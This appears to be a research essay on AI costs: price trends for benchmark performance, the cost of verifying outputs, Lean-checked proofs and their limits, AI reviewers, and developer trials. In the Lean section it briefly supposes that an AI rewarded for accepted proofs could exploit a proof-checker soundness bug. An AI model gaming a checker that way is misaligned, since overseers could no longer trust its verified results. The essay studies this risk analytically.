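The formula applies to one problem at a time, so dividing a model's average cost by its average score on a benchmark can mislead. The cheaper model's 25% might mean that it solves a quarter of the problems every time and never solves the others. Its cost-of-pass would then be $0.50 on the problems it can solve and infinite on the rest, however many times it retries, and the $2.00 figure would be wrong for every problem. GPT-5 had a similar all-or-nothing pattern on many of METR's tasks. The frontier version avoids this averaging error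 by using the cheapest solver for each problem separately.

A drawback of this solution is that the result depends on human pay. At the original pay rates, problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, cost $2.03 each on average when OpenAI's o3-mini and an expert were both available. At Indian pay rates, they cost $0.49. The model's prices were the same in both calculations, so most of the $2.03 was probably pay for the expert, who takes over when the model fails.

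Erol and colleagues also tracked the frontier cost across models released between May 2024 and February 2025. The part of the cost that was falling halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, another set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME. They also tested majority voting, in which a model answers several times and its most common answer is used. This can raise accuracy, but with three or four votes it never lowered the frontier cost.

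Cost-of-pass has a glaring flaw, which Erol and colleagues demonstrate. They told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA-Diamond it got one answer in four right at almost no expense, for a cost-of-pass of $0.0002. The lowest cost-of-pass from a genuine attempt was $8.07. Guessing scores better because the formula has no penalty for wrong answers. The formula also assumes that somebody can tell which answer is right, and it excludes the cost of checking unless an analyst adds it. One remedy is to require a model to give the same answer when the options are reordered, and another is to put a price on each failure.

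### How fast the price of fixed performance falls

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, assembled what they believe is the largest dataset on the cost of running AI benchmarks. It covers GPQA-Diamond, a practice version of AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. They used the Internet Archive to recover price lists that the testing firm Artificial Analysis published between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied each model's lowest price by the number of tokens the model used in Epoch AI's tests. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond.

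They then fitted an equation to each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂ t

The logit stretches the ends of the percentage scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. β₂ is the yearly change in log price for models with the same score. The main estimate excludes every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer who cared only about score and price would ignore it.

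The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on AIME (5.3 to 25.9). The reported summary of these results is a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. With all models included, the falls were 3.8-fold and 7.0-fold respectively.

Some of this price drop comes from cheaper chips and from competition squeezing profit margins, rather than from better AI methods. To take out the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so no seller can charge much more than its costs. The GPQA-Diamond price for these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, and dividing that out leaves a factor of 3.2. They attribute this factor to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and training small models to imitate large ones. The full 5.3-fold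 fall is then the product of 3.2 from algorithms, 1.4 from hardware and 1.2 from competition. On AIME, the factor for algorithms is almost the same, at 3.3, but the factor for competition is 2.5.

This estimate is a remainder, so it attributes to algorithms any fall in prices that had another, unmeasured cause. It also holds only for the models that offered the best value. Across all the open-weight models, the price of reaching a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from hardware improvements alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the makers of the other models had other goals, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the threefold figure describes the best available methods and not what a typical new model achieved.

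### Why earlier estimates ran from 9-fold to 900-fold

In 2025 Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had found that prices had fallen much faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Whenever a model set a record on one of six benchmarks, they took its score as a threshold and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match it. They calculated a separate trend for each threshold and required only four models per trend.

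In Epoch's table of prices, the slowest decline is in the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a programming test. That price fell from $3.25 per million tokens in June 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, which is 27-fold in 18 months, or 9-fold a year. The fastest appears to be for GPT-4o's score on GPQA-Diamond, where the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months of 2024. Extending the line through the only four models in that trend to a full year gives a fall of roughly 900-fold, but the price actually fell about 60-fold.

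Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. They priced whole benchmark runs instead of single tokens, they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and they left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The first reason matters because reasoning models write long intermediate working that the buyer pays for, so Cottier and colleagues excluded them. They compared both methods on the remaining models. Where the results differed most, the cost of a run fell 200-fold per year and the price per token fell 400-fold. Token counts therefore explain at most about a factor of two within Epoch's sample.

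The third reason fits poorly with Epoch's results. The fastest trends began after January 2024, and when Cottier and colleagues removed the older data, the median price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold. The small number of models is probably the better explanation, since a line through four prices over a few months can be very steep by chance.

The two studies do agree that prices fall faster at higher levels of performance. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price fell 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest, so a single yearly rate for "the price of AI" would not show how much the decline varies with performance.

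### Cheaper performance, dearer records

While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can happen. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Any given score costs less on each year's expenditure curve, but developers chasing records move so far along the curve that they spend more than before.

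Higher spending accounts for part of the progress in scores. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that GPQA-Diamond scores among the best-value models rose roughly half as fast when cost was held fixed. On their estimates, a model family at 50% would reach about 79% after a year if spending could grow, but only 66% if it couldn't. The same adjustment cut the rate of progress by about a fifth on SWE-bench Verified and by less on AIME. These are associations, and more expensive models may differ from cheaper ones in other ways. Among only the seven models that had set GPQA-Diamond records, adjusting for cost made no difference, though seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from that of price.

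List prices by market tier show the same split. Du (2026) finds that the prices of economy models halved every 1.1 years, while those of flagship models showed almost no trend. Halving every 1.1 years is only a 1.9-fold fall per year, well short of 5- to 10-fold. The fall is slower because Du tracks the price of a product category rather than a fixed level of performance, and today's economy models are far better than those of two years ago.

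The price of a fixed level of performance is still falling quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's combined index at about 15% of the cost per task (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Prices have also fallen on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task in ARC Prize's review of 2025, and by the following June, Opus 4.8 at its lowest setting scored 62.2% at $1.68.

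ARC Prize's annual competition comes close to measuring score at fixed spending. ARC Prize describes the limit as $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 a task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 a task. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%. The limit allowed the later winner to spend at most about twice as much per task, so better methods must explain most of the gain. However, entrants build their systems for this one kind of puzzle, so the gain may not carry over to other work.

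The newest test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,098 with reasoning at its highest setting, and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning switched off. The lower score probably cost more because a model that doesn't think ahead wastes moves, and every move costs money. Testers then ran the same model in software that preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and at a high reasoning setting it scored 99.9% for $18,817. The price of a given level of performance therefore depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

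ARC Prize also estimates the human cost per game in two ways. The first is pay: participants received about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. The second is the price of electricity equivalent to the energy their brains used, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game and makes people look about 19,000 times cheaper. ARC Prize calls energy the closer comparison with AI. Pay is the better comparison for anyone deciding whether to hire a person or use a model, because the model's price also covers much more than electricity.

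### List prices, tokens and the choice of test

Nearly all of these figures use list prices, not what the service costs to provide. A company that sells below cost to win customers lowers the price of performance without any technical progress, and it can raise the price again later. Gundlach and colleagues removed models listed at a price of zero, which they took to be promotions, but a partial subsidy can't be identified from the price alone. Their comparison with open-weight models helps, though companies that host those models can also sell at a loss. Cottier and colleagues found no clear evidence that shrinking margins explained the price falls they measured. List prices could also understate technical progress if providers keep part of their future savings, as the consultancy Gartner (2026) expects.

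A model's published price can include separate rates for input, output and cached input, which is text that the model has already processed and reads again. OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. It cut the price of cached input by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40, so an agent that rereads the same files at every step saves much more than 20%. Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for cached input, which makes up a significant part of the cost on SWE-bench Verified.

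The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it uses, and Gartner estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many per task as an ordinary chatbot. If the price per token falls tenfold while a company moves from a chatbot to an agent that uses 30 times as many tokens, its bill per task triples. The agent may well do better work, but a chart of token prices wouldn't show that or the larger bill.

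The choice of benchmark is harder to correct for. Developers can train a small, cheap model on material close to a popular test, deliberately or by accident, and the price of a given score then falls faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure. Cottier and colleagues think such training has become more common since 2024, when their fastest trends begin. Repairs to real software should be a better guide to useful work than exam questions, but data are scarce. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 4.7-fold yearly fall in price on SWE-bench Verified from 13 data points, with an interval from a 32-fold fall to a price increase.

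## The cost of an output that has been checked

Benchmarks come with an answer key, so a price measured on a benchmark leaves out the work of finding out which answers are right. People who use AI at work have no answer key, so they pay for each attempt and then have to decide whether to accept it, which usually takes somebody's time.

### Adding the check to the price

Cost-of-pass divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. To include checking, let g be the generation cost of one output, v its verification cost, and q the share of outputs that are correct. If someone checks every output, throws away the wrong ones and tries again, each attempt costs g + v, and a correct output takes 1/q attempts on average:

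cost of a correct, checked output = (g + v) / q

Suppose a freelancer writes a report for $100, checking it costs $20, and 80% of such reports are correct. A correct, checked report then costs $120 / 0.8, or $150. An AI model writes the same kind of report for $1, but only half of its reports are correct, and checking still costs $20. A correct, checked report now costs $21 / 0.5, or $42, which is only about 3.6 times cheaper even though writing each report became 100 times cheaper.

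Further improvements have very different effects on the $42:

| Change | Generation | Checking | Share correct | Cost of a correct, checked report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | $20 | 50% | $42.00 |
| Generation becomes free | $0 | $20 | 50% | $40.00 |
| More reports are correct | $1 | $20 | 80% | $26.25 |
| Checking takes half the time | $1 | $10 | 50% | $22.00 |

The price of a given benchmark score has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year. However long that continues, it can save this buyer at most $2 a report. Better models help mainly by raising the share of reports that are correct or by making reports easier to check.

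### Errors that get past the checker

The formula assumes a checker who never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that the checker accepts every correct report and 10% of the wrong ones. If 50 of 100 reports are correct, the checker accepts those 50 and five wrong ones, so 9% of the accepted reports are wrong. If only ten are correct, the same checker accepts those ten and nine wrong ones, so 47% of the accepted reports are wrong. To get back to 9%, the checker would have to accept only 1.1% of the wrong reports instead of 10%.

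Stricter checking takes longer, so verification cost depends partly on how strict the checker chooses to be. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a sensible worker would check a draft. The chance of finding a defect rises with checking time, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. In the paper's example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, while a missed defect means 600 minutes lost later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. The best checking time is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are defective and under a minute when 1% are.

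In this model, a worker who knows the error rate passes on a defective draft about 0.85% of the time, whether the AI is mediocre or good, because the worker checks a better AI less. Progress therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the AI is so good that the worker stops checking. The exact result depends on the assumed detection curve, and it did not hold when Lijo tried other curves. A safer general conclusion is that a study reporting only the time saved can't show whether a tool is worth using. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

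### What review does to GDPval's figures

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these costs matter for ordinary office work. Professionals in 44 occupations turned their own work into test tasks, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. On 220 of the tasks, other experts compared each model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They preferred the work of GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, 39% of the time. Counting only the model's own time and price, GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the professionals.

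Patwardhan and colleagues then added an expert who reviews each draft. In one version, the expert reviews a single draft and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. According to Lijo, a professional needed 404 minutes per task on average, review took 109, and GPT-5 took about 4.5. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as the professional working alone. In the other version, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. That takes (4.5 + 109) / 0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast. This is the checked-output formula with minutes in place of dollars. The cost savings also shrink, from 474-fold to 1.18-fold in the first version and 1.63-fold in the second.

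| Model | Share of drafts preferred | Speed, model time only | Speed, one draft and then redo | Speed, repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

The better models took longer to write drafts, so a chart of raw speed would show AI getting worse. The trend reverses when review time is included. With repeated drafting, GPT-4o more than doubled the total time a task took, while GPT-5 cut it by more than a quarter.

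The reviewed figures probably understate the benefit of using GPT-5, because a draft can lose to a professional's work and still be usable. When another group of experts rated a sample of the losing drafts, they most often chose "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only that share of the losing drafts needed redoing, the one-draft method would be about 2.2 times as fast as working by hand. The baseline also leaves out the review that a professional's own work would normally get. However, the calculation doesn't account for the harm from catastrophic mistakes, and roughly 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic".

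Lijo calculates the range that these assumptions allow, from 1.12 to 3.56 times as fast, instead of choosing one. The top figure assumes that every draft is acceptable or takes no time to fix. Even a perfect model that answered instantly would be only 404 / 109, or 3.7, times as fast if somebody spent 109 minutes reviewing each draft. That limit still applies to the much better models of late 2026, though the 109 minutes come from graders who were comparing several pieces of work, and a manager might be quicker. Recorded times would be better than assumed ones. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) includes a comparison based on experts who used AI, which timed their prompting, monitoring, review and corrections.

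### A model in which checking is the bottleneck

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, published in February 2026 by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. It gives every task i two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w · t(i) / S

Tasks run from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. K combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI, w is the wage of a human expert, and S is the expert's stock of experience. The feedback delay t(i) is the time before a mistake comes to light, which is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches and years for a bad investment. Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage. They can afford to verify it when the cost is below a budget B, which depends on how much a mistake would hurt them. The two conditions divide work into four zones:

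| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, of which 70 are cheap to automate, 50 are affordable to verify, and 40 are both. Those 40 tasks make up the Safe Industrial Zone, so the verifiable share is 40%. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that firms can automate minus the share they can verify, or 20 percentage points. The Runaway Risk Zone, where firms have a reason to use AI without checking it, contains 30 tasks. The gap is smaller because it also subtracts the ten tasks that people can verify but AI can't do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and use the gap as a rough gauge of pressure. Counting the 30 tasks directly would be a better measure of the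 danger.

As K grows, more tasks become cheap to automate, while verification still depends on human experience. Automation also erodes that experience, because juniors learn to judge work by doing it. The model expresses this as

change in S = routine work + deliberate practice − d · S

where d is the rate at which experience fades or leaves with retiring staff. In the long run, S settles at routine work plus practice, divided by d. If AI takes over half of the routine work and nobody adds practice, such as simulated cases, experience eventually halves and the cost of verifying every task doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". Experienced staff face a related problem, since their corrections to AI's work become training data that make their own jobs easier to automate.

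Catalini and colleagues chose the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as inputs rather than estimating them, and two of their assumptions are questionable. They multiply the wage by the feedback delay, so judging a five-year investment costs five years of an expert's pay, even if the expert spends only an afternoon on it. They argue that the expert remains answerable for the outcome throughout, which is reasonable for a fund manager but much less so for a journal's referee, who is rarely answerable for a paper after publication. The effect of experience is also uncertain. More experienced experts make verification cheaper if the wage is fixed, but more expensive in an extension where pay rises faster than experience.

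Catalini and colleagues take their data from other studies. The most relevant found that employment fell among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, with the fall concentrated where AI replaces people instead of assisting them. That supports the claim that juniors are getting less practice, though the Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs. It doesn't show that the next generation will be worse at checking, which would take years to observe. Catalini and colleagues also cite a study of robotic surgery in which trainee surgeons had to learn essential skills outside their normal training. This is closer to the mechanism in the model, but the study covers only one specialty and the robots were not AI agents.

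### Proofs that a computer can check

In the model, human time limits verification. We can test this in mathematics, where machines now do much of the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called its kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and a few accepted axioms. Until recently, writing a proof in this form took so much labour that few people tried. Mathematicians proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, but there was no formally verified proof until 2005, according to *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

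On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked it out with Anthropic's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean long. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the proof's correctness was settled in about a day. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics built by Lean users, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted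 the proof.

Checking the proof took little machine time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged checks of all 175,187 modules on the day of the release, and one of the independent checkers checked the full proof in 28 minutes. So verification does not always stay slow. Volunteers verified a proof of one of the most famous problems in mathematics in about a day, though nobody could have read it in a year.

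They could do it so quickly because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the formal statement more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Experts needed to understand only that statement and the definitions behind it, not the 17 million lines. Verifying a formal proof therefore takes human work to get the statement right and machine work to check the steps. People need to do the human work only once for a famous conjecture, because every attempted proof can use the same statement, but somebody has to do it again for a new theorem that relies on new definitions.

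Formal proof also moves work from the checker to the author, who has to supply the code. The cost of doing so varies widely. OpenAI proved in 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down even when the fluid starts smoothly and at rest. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that putting the argument into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. A reader's comment on the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) puts the computing cost at $1 million to $2 million, without giving a source. At the low end, Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model.

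### What the proof checker leaves to people

A large release from OpenAI shows why "it comes with Lean code" can mean much less than it did for the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2026 the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean kept the others free of errors. Since about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, there was about a one in six chance that all three would lack it by coincidence, and a higher chance if a single mistake had spread to all three.

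Some of the code also proves less than the manuscript does. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a count from the same post: for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main theorem. In one manuscript, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the manuscript. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who assumed from the word "Lean" that a computer had checked the main result would have been wrong.

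A more recent case follows the same pattern. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six manuscripts claiming that a space can have the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere without being smoothly equivalent to the standard one. One such space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and according to a public build report, Lean accepted the proof of one example. The manuscripts also contain the broader claim that there are infinitely many, as reported in GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), but Lean's check of the one example doesn't cover that claim.

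Even when the code states the main theorem, it may not state what the mathematician meant. A formal theorem about every number that is both greater than one and less than zero is true whatever it goes on to say, because there are no such numbers. Lean would accept a proof of it, but the theorem would be worthless. Real mistakes of this kind are harder to spot because the contradiction may lie several definitions deep. The risk is greatest when AI writes the statement as well as the proof. At the start-up Axiom, researchers give a model a problem in ordinary language, the model translates it into Lean and proves it, and a separate program checks every step of the proof (Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026)). A person still has to check that the translation matches the original problem, because the program can't.

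Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof, and an AI rewarded for accepted proofs might find such a fault before people do. Xena recommends a series of tests for AI-generated code and noted in mid-November that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. The Riemann proof passed these tests, and the use of several independent checkers makes a hidden bug unlikely to be a problem there.

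A correct proof may also leave mathematicians without an explanation. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the Riemann proof still had no complete account that people could follow five days after its release. In *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, Saunders (2026) describes the mathematician Terence Tao's toy model of what happens when solving speeds up more than explaining does. At first, a hard problem takes six months to solve and one month to write up, and 90 of every 100 solutions get a careful write-up. Then solving takes a day and a write-up takes three weeks, which yields 5,000 solutions and 500 careful write-ups. Mathematicians have more than five times as many good explanations, but the share of solutions with one has fallen from 90% to 10%. The numbers are invented, though the mechanism seems sound.

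Some Lean experts want the field to slow down for related reasons. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a hurried one would waste resources at best and would more likely do lasting damage. Poor definitions could cause such damage, since thousands of later proofs might build on them before anyone noticed.

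### Programs with proofs

The same methods work for software, which programmers usually check by testing. A test shows that a program works on the inputs tried, while a proof can cover every input. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers build into their own software. In some cases Claude had to repair bugs first. Experts had earlier spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. But the seL4 proof covers everything the specification says the system should do, whereas Claude's proofs cover selected security properties.

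One of Claude's proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, provided they run as a single thread and the input is below a set size. Memory errors are common and dangerous, but the proof doesn't show that the library gives the right answers, or that it is safe in a program that runs several threads at once. "123 verified libraries" is therefore a count of proofs about particular properties, and a buyer would need to read each property to know how much testing remains.

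Another limit is that the proof may cover a different program from the one people run. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, told an audience in March 2026 that a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and then proved the translation correct for every possible input (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*). Most computers still run the C version, which the proof doesn't cover. Amazon's cloud division addresses this gap in Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs to see whether they agree, according to the Lean project's website. This last step is ordinary testing, so it covers only the inputs they try.

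Another commenter on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* argues more broadly that a proof shows a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. A bank can prove that its software applies a lending rule to every applicant exactly as written, but the rule may still break the law. The commenter adds that cheap proofs still help, because people can revise a specification and quickly see the consequences.

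### Checks that need an experiment or a judgement

Much professional work has no formal statement to prove. Catalini and colleagues group protein folding with mathematics as a field where checking is easy, but confirming a predicted structure requires measuring the real protein in a laboratory. They also mention thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make long before anyone had established its effects. Checks like these require money, materials and waiting time, which cheaper AI does not reduce.

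AI can still lower the cost of a checked result by proposing better candidates. Suppose a laboratory test costs $10,000 and one candidate in 100 passes. Each success then costs about $1 million, whether a candidate costs $1 or $100 to generate. If a better model raises the success rate to one in 20, each success costs about $200,000. In fields that depend on experiments, the share of candidates that pass is therefore a much more useful measure of AI progress than the price of generating them.

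In a May 2026 paper, Ma lists the steps in checking a scientific paper and separates its novelty and significance from its validity, meaning whether the evidence supports its claims. An expert can often form a first impression of novelty and significance from the abstract, but judging validity means following the whole argument. Ordinary prose makes this harder because every reader has to work out again what the author already knows, which is which evidence supports each claim. Suppose this checking takes each reader six hours, and ten people need to rely on the paper. If the author spends eight hours setting out the argument's structure and this halves everyone's checking time, the readers save 30 hours, for a net saving of 22.

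Ma proposes doing this with "blueprints", diagrams that link each claim to its evidence and assumptions. The idea comes from Lean, whose users break a large theorem into small pieces that different people can work on. So far there is a prototype. A computer can confirm that each piece of a Lean proof is valid, but a blueprint can't show that a laboratory took its measurements correctly.

The evidence Ma collects suggests that software is not yet a good substitute for a careful referee. Automated systems missed far too many significant errors in manuscripts to work as a filter, and systems that assess whether social-science results can be reproduced had similar problems. These tests predate the models of late 2026, so today's systems may well do better. Ma doubts that better AI would be enough, because one author with a better generator can produce many more papers, whereas a better checker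 has to be applied to each paper in turn. But that is a problem only if each check stays expensive. If software could reliably check a paper for a dollar, checking would scale as easily as writing.

Reviewers are already using AI. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews of manuscripts for a major AI conference. A system called AI Scientist-v2 also wrote a paper whose review scores were above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Ma takes this as a sign that checking is now the bottleneck. Neither fact shows whether AI reviews are any good. A convincing trial of AI peer review would plant known errors in manuscripts and compare how many AI and human reviewers find.

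Agreement with human reviewers is easier to measure but less informative. On GDPval, the automated grader chose the same piece of work as a human expert 66% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. By this standard, the grader was almost as good as a second expert, and it was faster and cheaper. But the standard is low. Experts disagreed on nearly three comparisons in ten, so another qualified person might well reverse the result of a paid check.

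### AI as the checker

An AI reviewer could cut the cost of checking. If it checked the $1 report from the first example for $1 instead of $20, the cost of a correct, checked report would fall from $42 to $4. This works only if the reviewer catches the errors, and it may have the same weaknesses as the AI that wrote the report.

Suppose again that a tenth of the reports are correct and a reviewer lets through 10% of the wrong ones, so that 47% of accepted reports are wrong. A second reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's would cut that to 8%. If the second reviewer misses half of the errors the first one missed, the figure is 31%, and if they miss all of them, it stays at 47% and the money spent on the second review is wasted. The number of reviews is therefore a poor measure of quality unless somebody also measures how often reviewers miss the same errors.

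*Some Simple Economics of AGI* includes this danger as a penalty for shared errors, which it assumes to be large. Under that assumption, more AI checking makes a growing share of work look verified while the work gets worse. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray quotes Catalini, who calls the result a false sense of confidence. The concern is reasonable, but the size of the penalty is a guess and would depend on which models a company paired. For First Proof, a set of research problems in mathematics, OpenAI had one of its models go back and forth with ChatGPT to verify and polish proofs, and people then chose the best attempt for some problems. Two models from one company are more likely to miss the same errors than two from different companies, but OpenAI's process, which the company admits was not a clean experiment, can't show how much more likely.

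An AI reviewer can also miss errors because it doesn't check for them. Lijo tested this with short briefs that each contained nine financial figures, and put a deliberate error in some of the briefs. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up each figure in the companies' official filings. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes spent and each missed error as ten hours lost. In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the reviewer knew this, it missed no errors. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Skipping the lookups saved about 21 minutes per brief, but the missed errors lost about 135 minutes per brief.

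A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the error all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed one. The model missed errors because it skipped lookups, which a company could fix by requiring every lookup. The test used one model, which followed costs written into its instructions, and figures with a clear right answer, so the result may not apply to work that calls for judgement.

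Claude helped to find the Riemann proof, and Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the checks. This was safer than relying on Claude's opinion, because the verdict came from proof checkers that other people had written. An AI reviewer is most trustworthy when it runs a test that doesn't depend on its own judgement, such as a proof checker or a lookup in an official record.

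Sometimes the review isn't worth paying for. In another part of Lijo's experiment, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote briefs for Sonnet to review. Haiku made no mistakes in 140 briefs, so the review corrected nothing. Having Sonnet review Haiku's work cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. At the costs given in the instructions, a company could safely skip the review if fewer than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. To be 95% confident that the error rate was that low, it would first have to check about 67 briefs and find no errors.

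## Effects measured in actual work

Most of the costs in these calculations come from test tasks or invented examples. Field measures use data from real work, such as how long employees need for a job, how many of an agent's changes a project keeps, or how much a country produces per hour. This avoids the artificial tidiness of benchmark tasks, but each job happens only once. If a programmer finishes a repair in three hours with AI, nobody sees how long it would have taken without it. Field measures differ mainly in how they estimate what would have happened without AI.

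### Trials with and without AI

In a randomised trial, chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. With enough tasks, both groups get a similar mix of hard and easy ones, so a clear difference in average time is probably due to the AI.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in the first half of 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

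The 19% is no guide to what AI does today, because the tools of that time are long out of date and people who know their code that well have less to gain from help. The gap between what the developers believed and the times measured is still more relevant, because it concerns people rather than models.

METR then ran a follow-up with newer models, and the results came out in February. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the newer models do speed developers up, but the trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part, or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose a developer has ten four-hour tasks. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the rest, saving 15 of the 40 hours, or 37.5%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers six tasks and measures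 a saving of 3 hours out of 24, or 12.5%.

Many developers also now run several agents at once. If three tasks take two hours each but overlap completely, timing each task separately gives a total of six hours, although the developer spent only two. Better AI makes both problems worse, since people become less willing to work without it and can leave more agents running unattended. If a trial today found a small effect, that would therefore be weak evidence that the true effect is small.

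METR is looking at replacements, such as having software analyse the transcripts of agents' work. That would cover the tasks developers refuse to do by hand. But someone or some model would have to estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and the strength of a trial was that it didn't rely on such estimates.

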